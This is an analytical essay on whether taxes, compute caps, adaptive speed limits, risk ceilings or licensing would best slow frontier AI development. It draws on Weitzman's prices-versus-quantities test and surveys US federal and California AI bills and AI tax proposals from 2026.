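But a tax collected before any harm occurs must also have its rate set before then. Officials who tax factory smoke can measure the damage and correct the rate. With AI, they would have to guess the probability of something that has never happened, and several years without a disaster would do little to improve the guess. Someone who puts the probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.14% would both expect no disaster in those years, but before counting any benefits, the first would want a tax 35 times as high as the second.

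## Would a limit work better than a tax?

A government could set a cap, a legal limit on a quantity such as research compute, instead of guessing the right tax. If officials knew exactly how labs would respond, the choice would hardly matter. In the earlier example, a £20 tax cut research from 100 units to 80, and a cap of 80 units would do the same. The main difference is that the treasury would collect £1,600 from the tax, while labs would keep that money under a cap if the government didn't charge them for the research it allowed.

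But officials don't know how labs will respond to a tax. It fixes the price labs pay for another unit, but they may use more or less than the government intended. A cap fixes the quantity directly, though its cost to the labs is uncertain. Suppose a government wants to cut research from 50% of labs' compute to 7.7%, which in Gan's model delays the end of the takeoff period by a year. If doubling the price of research compute halves the amount labs use, this takes a tax of about 550%. If labs are half as responsive as that, the same tax leaves research at about 20% of compute and the delay is less than six months. If they are twice as responsive, research falls to about 1% and the delay is 26 months. A cap produces the 12-month delay in all three cases. However, labs under the cap might be willing to pay anything from $2.50 to $42 for another dollar's worth of chips, and the government wouldn't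 know how much it was making them give up.

### Weitzman's test

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax is better when the marginal cost of cutting back rises more steeply than the marginal benefit falls. Here the marginal cost is what labs lose by giving up one more unit of research, and the marginal benefit is the harm that outsiders avoid. If both change at a steady rate, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

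*σ*²(*C* − *B*) / 2*C*²,

where *C* is how much the marginal cost rises with each unit given up, *B* is how much the marginal benefit falls, and *σ*² is the variance of the labs' marginal cost, a measure of how unsure the government is about it. The tax is better if *C* is larger than *B*.

Suppose the *q*-th unit of research is worth either £(110 − *q*) or £(90 − *q*) to the labs, with equal probability, and the government must act before it knows which. If every unit does £20 of harm, a £20 tax leads labs to do the efficient amount of research in both cases, which is 90 units in the first and 70 in the second. A cap of 80 units loses £50 in either case, because it blocks ten units worth more than the harm they do in the first and allows ten worth less than that in the second. The formula also gives £50, since *C* is 1, *B* is 0 and *σ*² is 100.

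Now suppose the first 70 units are harmless, and each later unit does £2 more harm than the one before. The 80th unit still does £20 of harm, so the tax and the cap stay the same. But *B* is now 2, and the cap is better by £50. When labs value research highly, the tax lets them go on to the 90th unit, which does £40 of harm.

The extreme case is a threshold, where research is harmless up to, say, 85 units but any more causes a £5,000 disaster. A cap of 85 prevents the disaster at the lowest possible cost. A tax would have to be £25 a unit to stop labs at 85 when research is more valuable. If research turned out to be less valuable, the same tax would cut it to 65 units, wasting £300 without preventing any harm.

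felipecalerof reasons in the same way, and recommends caps for misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption. But the argument for a cap depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster would cost £2,200 and is equally likely to strike at any of the first 110 units. Each unit then does £20 of harm on average, and the tax is better again. A fear of sudden catastrophe therefore supports a cap only if tests or other evidence can show that the danger is getting close.

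Weitzman's formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm, although the harm is what people disagree about most with AI. Labs ignore the harm when they decide how much research to do, so misjudging it costs the same on average under a tax as under a cap. This changes if the harm and the value of research rise together. If each unit does £30 of harm when labs value research highly and £10 when they don't, the best amount is 80 units in both cases, so a cap of 80 loses nothing and the tax loses £50.

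An advantage of taxes is that the most valuable uses of compute continue, but felipecalerof notes an exception when the highest bidders are also the riskiest. AI research may well be such a case. If AI systems became able to build their own successors, research compute would be both worth more to labs and more dangerous.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo make a stronger case for caps. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people gradually learn which by using it and by waiting. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and perhaps more. It is more eager than the regulator to scale up, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can set any tax based on how the firm has scaled up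 so far, and a ban counts as an infinite tax.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or how keen it is, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee. They find each policy's worst outcome for society across the different kinds of firm, then choose the policy whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one policy is worth £100 with a well-informed firm and £20 with an ill-informed one, while another is worth £60 and £50. The second has the better guarantee, even though its average is lower if both kinds of firm are equally likely.

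They prove that an adaptive speed limit has the best guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only what it knows, then sets the cap there and charges no tax below it. It updates the cap as evidence arrives, so it can raise the cap after a reassuring test result or hold it in place after a worrying one.

No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than running the firm itself. The speed limit never does worse than that. A keen firm will go up to the limit unless it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon might, and a regulator who knew the same would want it to be cautious too. Under a tax, a firm might hold back only because of the tax.

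Some other policies have an equally good guarantee, but they all set the same limit, and none makes the firm pay a net amount for reaching it. The speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour now to influence the new ones. The proof that only the speed limit has this property assumes a finite number of technology levels.

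The speed limit and Weitzman's test give different answers because the regulator lacks different information in each case. Weitzman's tax does well when research becomes more valuable to labs, because it lets them do more research and their gain counts as a gain to society. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm that wants to go faster may have good news or may care less about the harm, and the regulator can't tell which.

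The result also depends on the firm being at least as keen as the regulator to advance the technology. A lab that ignores more benefits than harms might go too slowly, in which case a cap would do nothing but a subsidy could help. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rival labs and countries. It also assumes the regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the limit. A regulator with good information about labs' motives might do better on average with a different policy.

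Koh and Sanguanmoo focus on learning, but say the result still holds if people can use the time to make a harmful technology safe.

### Limiting the danger itself

A government could also limit the danger and let labs go as fast as they can within that limit. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could promise a similar ceiling and also promise that no advance would arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is meant to keep a foreign rival from pulling ahead.

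Gan's ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the last system in the takeoff period would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months, even if all compute went to safety research and it were as productive as Gan assumes. The takeoff period can last 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

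One policy that can work is for labs to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. By then their compute has grown so much that they need only an eighth of it for development, and the rest goes to safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because labs serve nobody until month 30.

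The policy achieves both promised results only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The 8% risk applies at that minimum, and the risk falls to 2% at the full assumed productivity. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, Gan doesn't know whether some other policy would work.

Better evidence would reduce the services lost by keeping the promises. A government that could be sure of the full productivity could require only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and labs could then give customers 39% of their compute. The loss would fall from 13% of five-year services to 4.1%, again with a risk of about 8%.

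These cost estimates may be too low. Gan assumes that labs' compute keeps doubling every six months under any rule, but a lab with no customers for two and a half years would need investors or governments to pay for that growth.

A ceiling on danger leaves the length of the delay uncertain. The version of the ceiling that Gan simulates would delay some advances by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how labs divide their compute make the dates of advances known but leave the level of danger uncertain.

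Gan compares the two approaches under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Requiring labs to reserve minimum shares of compute for safety and customers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. The ceiling can raise the probability because it slows labs late in the takeoff period, when the systems they keep running are already dangerous.

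A monthly ceiling is also weaker than it sounds, because the risk accumulates. Thirty months at Gan's limit would bring the probability of catastrophe to 77%, slightly higher than at full speed, although the policies Gan simulates stay well below the limit most of the time. Enforcing a limit would also require measuring the danger, which for now means relying on outside assessors' judgment.

Taxing the assessed danger wouldn't avoid this problem. At the value of life that Jones uses, the tax on a 1% chance of killing every American would be $34 trillion. No lab could pay that every month, so the tax would amount to a ban.

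### A cap with a tax below it

A government can use a tax and a cap together. In the earlier example, the labs' *q*-th unit is worth either £(110 − *q*) or £(90 − *q*). If each unit does £20 of harm and going past 85 units also causes the £5,000 disaster, then with only a £20 tax, labs with the higher values use 90 units and cause the disaster. With only a cap of 85, labs with the lower values use all 85 units, when 70 would be best. With both, labs use 85 units in the first case and 70 in the second, which is the best outcome in each.

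felipecalerof proposes a system of this kind, for use if slowing down becomes necessary. It would limit the total research compute that each company may use in a year. Below the limit, companies would pay a tax that rises with the amount they use, starting high enough to spare small ones. The system would also limit the size of any single training run, partly because a large run is harder to pass off as something else. Companies could earn a higher research limit by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, which gives them a reason to spend more on safety.

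The tax would slow research less as AI becomes more profitable, because companies will pay it and do more research. This also relieves some of the pressure that builds up behind a restriction. A cap fixed at today's level would become more restrictive over time. If research compute would otherwise double every six months, the cap would allow only a quarter of the uncapped amount after a year and a sixteenth after two. felipecalerof therefore wants officials to keep adjusting both the tax and the cap.

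The tax appears to conflict with Koh and Sanguanmoo's result that the regulator should charge nothing below the limit. The tax makes sense if the regulator sets the limit only to prevent a catastrophe and uses the tax to address other harms, which is roughly what felipecalerof intends. If the limit already accounts for every harm, adding a tax can stop research that the regulator would want.

felipecalerof admits that a limit on each company would hold back only the leaders, so followers would catch up. Companies might also split themselves in two to get a second allowance, or classify research as work for customers.

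### Permits, liability and licences

With tradable permits, the government caps total research compute and lets labs buy and sell shares of it. If one lab would pay £60 for another unit and a rival values its last unit at £20, both can gain from a sale. The total stays the same, and the government doesn't have to decide which lab needs the compute most. But felipecalerof points out that the harm from a unit of compute, unlike that from a tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on who uses it. If a start-up sold its permits to a leading lab, the danger would rise even though total research compute stayed the same.

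Liability makes a lab pay for the harm its systems cause. It works much like a tax, except that nobody has to set a rate in advance and that labs, which know their own systems best, have a reason to find and fix problems. It suits harms that victims can prove and labs can afford, such as a break-in by an AI agent. It can't deter a catastrophe well, because labs couldn't pay for the damage.

Licensing requires a lab to get approval before it trains or releases a system. Officials can then block a dangerous model and allow safer ones, which a tax on all research can't do. But they must decide what counts as safe enough, and experts disagree about both the dangers and the protections. If the standard is so strict that hardly any system passes, licensing works like a cap.

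### The bills of late 2026

American lawmakers who want to control the most advanced AI have mostly proposed approvals and limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced shortly before, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would be a licensing law that mainly restricts deployment, so a lab could still train a model and use it to help build the next one without releasing either.

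The SAFE AI Act goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as compute. These bounds would come close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit if the regulator updated them as it learned. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

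The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, and the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), says states could adopt stronger rules. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the law would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff period lasts at full speed in Gan's scenario.

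The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the original, has not formally joined the new version.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September would go much further than any of these. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Any bills already introduced will lapse if they have not passed before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

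California is considering a direct cap on AI research in SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for research on frontier AI, starting in April 2027. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring groups.

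A limit on the share of compute used for research is weaker than a limit on the amount. A lab that had to halve its research share could restore its research compute by doubling its total compute, and the labs in Gan's scenario already do that every six months. But *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that SB 27 could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow and even on how far they go, with the government deciding how those limits change. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year earlier the risk of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been too great. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

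Both California bills are early in the legislative process, and federal law could override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

### Which beliefs support a tax?

Someone who wants slower AI has good reason to choose a tax if they think each unit of research does moderate harm and no particular level of research is especially dangerous. Labs can then keep doing the research that is worth more than the harm, and the government doesn't need to know which research that is. But many people who fear a catastrophe think the harm is more than moderate. In the last section, a 5% danger at full speed implied a tax of $185 on each dollar of research compute. If each doubling of the price halves demand, that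 tax would end more than 99% of the labs' research. A government can make so large a cut more reliably with a limit, and it wouldn't have to work out how much labs would pay to stay ahead of their rivals.

Someone who expects tests to show when AI is becoming dangerous should prefer a limit that officials can adjust. If they think only a few models are dangerous, they should prefer licensing, provided it covers models that labs use internally.

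Someone who thinks delay is worthwhile only when labs use it to make AI safer should care most about rules that move compute into safety research. A tax on research compute makes capability research more expensive, but labs could use the freed chips to serve more customers instead of doing safety research. Someone who thinks that each advance is equally dangerous at any pace, and that the danger outweighs the benefits, should want to stop development rather than slow it.

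## Which AI taxes would slow what?

Lawmakers have proposed many taxes on AI, but few would directly slow the development of more capable systems. Ramzanali's list of 34, published in October 2026, has ten taxes on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and others on chips, data, automation and wealth. None specifically taxes research compute or training runs. Some would still slow development, but a badly timed token tax could speed it up.

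### Chips and electricity

A government could collect a tax on AI chips from the few companies that make or import them. Buyers would pay through higher prices, so they would buy fewer chips, keep old ones longer or install new ones abroad. The tax would not apply to chips that labs already own, so established labs would have an advantage over newcomers.

A general compute tax, which the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang has called for, makes both research and serving customers more expensive, but it may slow deployment more than development. Suppose the elasticity of demand for compute is one for customers but a half for labs' research, because the labs are racing. A 20% tax would then cut customers' compute by 17% and research compute by 9%. Such a tax is therefore a poor choice for someone who fears the next generation of models but wants people to use the current one. felipecalerof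 similarly objects that halting data-centre construction would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger.

Taxing data centres' electricity has much less effect, because electricity is a small part of what AI compute costs. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate in Virginia, adds about $135 to an annual cost of at least $6,000. If every data centre in the world paid this tax, and labs' demand for research compute had an elasticity of one, the takeoff period in Gan's scenario would last only three or four days longer.

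An electricity tax suits local harms better. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities already meter the electricity, so the tax is easy to collect. Operators could reduce their tax by using more efficient chips or moving to another state.

### Research compute, training runs and data

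A tax on research compute falls on the labs and slows development most directly, but labs could evade it by recording research as something else. felipecalerof would count every computing operation, including those in failed experiments, because spending and hours of chip time are easier to manipulate. Labs already track their compute closely, and inspectors could check the figures by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total.

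Some cases would still be unclear, such as a lab's finance team using the lab's own model, or a model writing text to train its successor. felipecalerof proposes counting any compute that the company controls and whose output helps its research in some way. Read literally, that could include the compute behind a customer's conversation if the lab later uses the conversation for training, so officials would need a more precise definition.

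A tax on training runs is easier to enforce, but final runs use only about a tenth of research compute. If a lab has 100 units of research compute and the tax makes it cut its final run from ten units to five, it can raise its experiments from 90 units to 95. Its next model is then smaller, but its methods improve slightly faster. This gain is limited because some methods work only in large models. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning, which would not have worked meaningfully in a model the size of GPT-2 (2019).

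A government could also tax the data that labs use for training. A flat charge per byte would fall heavily on medical imaging and genomics, where small models often use enormous datasets. To avoid this, the government could base the tax on the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data owed $1 billion, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents at the same rate. To stop labs from avoiding the tax by training in small steps, the government could add up all the data a model has ever used.

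A tax on training data comes close to a tax on training runs, since the compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data it processes. But a lab could avoid much of the data tax by going through the same data several times, or by training the model on problems that a computer can mark, which takes a lot of compute and little data. The tax would therefore change how labs train their models more than how fast the models improve. It makes more sense for someone who thinks AI companies owe money to the people whose work they use.

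### What does a token tax do to research?

AI companies would pay a token tax on the output they sell and pass some of it on to customers, so deployment would slow. Development could speed up or slow down. Serving customers would become less profitable, which would give a lab a reason to move chips into research. But the lab would also have less income to spend on research, and it would owe the tax on whatever that research later helped it sell.

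Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. Without a tax, it uses 50 to serve customers this year and 50 for research that will bring in sales next year. Revenue from each use grows with the square root of the compute, so doubling the compute raises revenue by 41%. The table shows how many units the lab would use for research under a 10% token tax.

| When the tax applies | If the number of chips is fixed | If the lab can buy fewer chips |
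|---|---|---|
| This year only | 55 | 50 |
| Both years | 50 | 40.5 |
| Next year only | 45 | 40.5 |

A temporary token tax, on this year's sales alone, gives a lab a reason to move chips from serving customers to research, so it can speed up development. A permanent tax takes the same share of revenue from both uses, because it also applies to next year's sales. The lab then has no reason to move chips between them, but it will buy fewer chips if it can, so a permanent tax tends to slow development.

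The column with a fixed number of chips is the better guide to the first year or so. If all the labs wanted fewer chips but factories kept making the same number, the price would fall until all the chips were sold. Later, chipmakers would build less capacity.

The example leaves out benefits of research that don't appear as token sales. For instance, a lab can use its best model to speed up its own work, and a tax on token sales makes that use relatively more attractive. The example also assumes that the lab can raise as much money as it wants. A lab with sales of £10 billion that spends £5 billion on research would lose £1 billion to the 10% tax if it couldn't pass the tax on to customers. If it also couldn't borrow, it might have to cut research by a fifth.

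Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so investors as well as customers are paying for their research. Investors care about future sales, which a permanent tax would reduce but a temporary one would hardly affect. felipecalerof expects lost revenue to slow development somewhat, but considers a token tax an unreliable way to slow it.

The tax's effect therefore depends most on how long labs and investors expect it to last. At low rates, the effect is small even if they expect the tax to be permanent. In the example, a permanent 2% tax cuts research compute by 4% if the lab can buy fewer chips. That would add about a week to the takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

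### Taxing only the most capable models

To address mass unemployment, felipecalerof recommends a tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability. The idea is that weaker models mostly help people do their jobs, while the most capable ones are more likely to replace them. A flat token tax discourages the use of both kinds of model.

felipecalerof isn't sure that this is true, and would let the evidence decide. If job losses turn out to depend on how much AI firms use, rather than on how capable it is, a flat tax is better. If even very capable models don't replace workers, the tax isn't needed.

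A tax of this kind would also slow development more than a flat tax at the same rate, because it reduces the reward for building a better model by more. Suppose a lab earns £100 from its current model and could earn £150 from a new one, a gain of £50. A 10% tax on both models would reduce the gain to £45, while a 10% tax on only the new model would reduce it to £35. However, the lab could avoid the tax by keeping the new model for its own research, which would worry someone whose main fear is AI that builds its own successors.

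The tax would also need a measure of capability. Computing used per question is a poor measure, because an inefficient model can use more than a more capable one. Firms could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Suppose a lab's model costs a firm £12 a task, an open-weight model costs £10, and the firm values the lab's better quality at £3 a task. The firm will switch to the open-weight model if the tax is more than £1 a task. Once firms switch, the tax won't slow anything if open-weight models can replace workers too.

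### Revenue, profits and shares

A tax on AI revenue works much like a token tax, but it also covers subscriptions and other products that companies don't sell by the token. It is easy to apply to a company that sells only AI. For a company such as Google, which builds AI into its search engine and email, officials would have to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI.

A tax on profits above the normal return falls on the owners of the most successful companies. Whether it slows development depends on how it treats losses. Suppose a research project costs £90 and has a 10% chance of earning £1,000, so it makes £10 on average. A 20% tax on the profit from a success costs the lab £18.20 on average, so it drops the project. If the government also refunds 20% of the loss from a failure, the project still makes £8 on average and the lab goes ahead.

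A tax with a higher rate on very large profits could slow development in another way. It would fall mainly on the lab that becomes the market leader, so it would weaken the labs' motive to race. Neither design would raise much revenue from unprofitable labs for now.

A levy on shares makes the government a part-owner. If it takes half of a company's shares once, the other owners keep half of any future profit and bear half of any future loss, so projects that were worth doing before are still worth doing. The levy can slow development if it applies again each time the company raises money, or if the government uses its votes to change what the company does.

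The table compares the targets.

| Target | Who pays | What slows | Belief that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chip buyers | Deployment and development | Both are too fast |
| Data centres' electricity | Data-centre operators | Very little | Data centres raise their neighbours' bills |
| Research compute | Labs | Development | New systems are dangerous, but using existing ones is fine |
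| Training runs | Labs that train large models | Growth in the size of models | Larger models are the main danger |
| Training data | Labs | Mostly the use of new data | AI companies should pay for the work they use |
| All tokens | AI companies and their customers | Deployment, and some development if the tax is permanent | Firms are replacing workers too quickly |
| Tokens from the most capable models | AI companies and their customers | Use of the newest models, and development | The newest models replace the most workers |
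| AI revenue | AI companies and their customers | Much the same as a token tax | Firms are replacing workers too quickly |
| Profits above the normal return | Owners of successful companies | Little, if the government shares losses | AI development has no net external cost, but the government needs money |
| Shares | Existing shareholders | Little, if the levy happens only once | The public should own part of the AI industry |

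### Can anyone define taxable compute?

Critics of compute taxes say nobody can clearly separate AI from other computing. Albrecht asks whether a chip that renders a video game would count as AI. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with taxing electricity, because a search engine's results can later become training data for a model.

One reply is that a tax can apply to anything above a certain size instead of defining AI, which would leave out video games without mentioning them. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, partly takes this approach. It covers models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold officials would adjust each year as training became more efficient. A facility can count as an AI data centre if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling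 that AI chips need. This rules out home computers, though a large site that did other work could still be included by mistake.

Tax authorities already make difficult distinctions like this. For example, the American tax credit for research requires officials to separate a company's research spending from its other spending.

That reply is weaker when the tax is very high. With a 20% tax, a lab that passes off $1 million of research as customer service saves $200,000. With a tax of $185 on each dollar, the rate that followed from a 5% danger at full speed, it saves $185 million. The problem of definition is manageable for a modest tax but much more serious for one large enough to reflect a substantial risk of catastrophe.

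### Tax relief for safety research

A government could also make safety research cheaper. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for this research and would let companies write off spending on testing and alignment faster than spending on capability. Customers who bought AI products certified as safe would also get a credit, and companies with dangerous products would pay a surcharge.

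An ordinary tax credit wouldn't help a lab that makes no profit and so owes no corporate tax. The government would have to pay the credit in cash or let the lab subtract it from another tax. For example, if research compute were taxed at 100% and safety research were exempt, a lab would pay $2 for a dollar's worth of compute used to make models more capable, but only $1 if it used that compute to make them safer.

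Labs would then have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research, which Arbel calls "safety-washing". Arbel would require detailed records and have tax officials use the industry's own benchmarks. But some research is both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell. Tax relief for safety research can even lead labs to go faster. In Gan's racing model, labs that did more safety work also did more capability research. Relief is therefore more useful for slowing development if it comes with a tax or a cap on other research.

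### Casar's token tax

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August, and it went to two House committees. PRIA's summary lists no votes on the bill.

Companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. A lab that sells all its tokens at the market price would always pay the 3%. The token tax would apply only if a lab's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, for example because it gives many away or uses them itself.

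The sources differ on whether the tax would cover a lab's own use of tokens. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes a tax on the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA describes one on the tokens they process. If a lab's own use is taxed, a lab that sells £100 of tokens and uses another £80 itself would owe £3.60 instead of £3, and each further pound of its own use would add 2p to its tax. That would be a small tax on AI that does AI research. But according to PRIA, the bill excludes some research uses, which could remove this effect.

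Either way, the tax is too small to slow AI much. If companies passed on the whole 3%, customers would buy about 3% less, assuming the elasticity of roughly one that Demirer and colleagues estimated. If the price of AI fell by 30% a year, the decline would offset the tax in about a month. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a higher rate of 10%.

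The link to unemployment could make the bill slow development slightly more than a fixed rate would. A lab that expects AI to put many people out of work should expect to pay a higher rate on its future sales, which makes research less attractive now. Casar's earlier proposal would have fallen more directly on development. The August bill taxes revenue, but in his May article Casar wanted to base the tax on the compute used to train models as well as the number of tokens, so that companies couldn't avoid it by changing how they count tokens.

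For open-weight models, the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, which would be hard to prove.

### Sanders's levy on shares

Sanders's bill is much broader than the one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that Osmonbekov describes. It would cover AI developers, chip companies, data-centre operators and robotics companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from those businesses. Each would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. Whenever a company issued more shares later, it would have to give the government an equal number.

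The later levy could slow development considerably, because it makes raising money expensive. A company that sells $10 billion of new shares to investors must also give the government $10 billion of shares for nothing. Its existing owners therefore gain only if the company turns the $10 billion it raised into more than $20 billion of value. Companies could borrow instead, but lenders may be reluctant to finance risky research. The levy would also apply to shares given to employees, so labs would have a reason to pay them in cash.

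Someone who wants the public to share in AI's profits without slowing AI could support the initial levy and drop the later one for shares sold to investors. If a company sells new shares at a fair price, the government owns a smaller part of a more valuable company, so its stake is worth the same as before.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Google's AI researchers could no longer rely on profits from search advertising, and their new company would have to give the government shares whenever it sold shares to investors. This may slow development at large technology companies more than the initial levy would.

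A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Its goals would include worker welfare and public safety, and its directors could put them ahead of profit. The commission could press a lab to slow down, but with half of the votes it couldn't outvote all the other shareholders combined. The public would receive money each year in proportion to the fund's value, which might make voters less keen on slowing the companies they own.

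Even if the government owned half of every leading lab, the bill would prohibit the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. The commission could ask each lab to be careful, but it couldn't use its votes to end a race between them by arranging for all of them to slow down together.

FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June.

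### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia's tax, which is already law, charges data centres 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. It covers all large data centres, whether or not they run AI. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the tax also applies to electricity that data centres generate themselves, so operators can't avoid it by building their own power plants. The first payments were due in September, according to the National Law Review (2026).

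The Uptime Institute (2026) calculates that a data centre with a maximum load of 100 megawatts would pay about $8.7 million a year. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, which corresponds to an average load of 6.23 gigawatts across all data centres. Above that load, the effective tax rate falls as the industry grows. At twice that load, the refunds would halve the rate to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

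Virginia still subsidises data centres despite the electricity tax. Their exemption from sales tax on equipment saved them about $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than three times the most the electricity tax can raise. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* says lawmakers considered ending the exemption and created the electricity tax as a compromise. Ending the exemption would have discouraged construction in Virginia more, though companies could have built elsewhere.

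### Other federal proposals

Most of the other federal proposals also target data centres or profits. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and raise an estimated $1.76 billion a year. The rate is slightly lower than Virginia's, so the tax would have a similarly tiny effect on the pace of AI development.

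Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in America and stopping them from writing off the full cost of their equipment at once. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would also end the write-off. These changes would make compute more expensive for both research and deployment. The Tax Foundation objects that they might drive construction abroad. In September, Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had proposed using taxes on technology companies to address job losses.

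A tax has one political advantage over a cap. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax on research compute might qualify, but a rate high enough to end most research could disqualify it. The Senate's rules exclude measures whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose, and a tax that stopped most research would raise almost nothing.

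## How should an AI tax be judged by those unsure whether slowing is good?

Someone unsure whether slower AI development is good still has to choose a tax rate, because having no tax means choosing a rate of zero. In the earlier example, a tax of £*t* on each unit of research compute changed welfare by *et* − *t*²/2, where *e* is the harm that a unit does to outsiders. Suppose *e* is equally likely to be £40 or −£20, where the negative value means that research benefits outsiders. The best single tax is the average of the two, £10. It raises welfare by £350 if research is harmful and lowers it by £250 if research is beneficial, for an average gain of £50.

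Someone who thinks slowing is probably bad can still favour a tax. If each unit of AI has a 10% chance of doing £400 of harm and a 90% chance of doing £20 of good, the average harm is £22. A £22 tax is then the best choice, even though it has a 90% chance of making things worse. But this depends on a small probability that nobody has measured. If the chance of harm is 4%, the average unit does about £3 of good, and the best policy is a small subsidy.

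### The value of finding out

If the government knew whether *e* was £40 or −£20, it could set a £40 tax in the first case and gain £800, or pay a £20 subsidy in the second and gain £200. The average gain would be £500, compared with £50 from the £10 tax, so knowing *e* is worth £450, nine times the gain from that tax. Even a test that is right only 80% of the time is valuable. The government should set a £28 tax after a worrying result and pay an £8 subsidy after a reassuring one, which gains £212 on average.

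This is a strong argument for paying for better tests, but it gives little reason to go without a tax in the meantime. If the government will learn the answer in a year whatever it does, a £10 tax still gains £50 on average during that year, and the government can change the tax afterwards.

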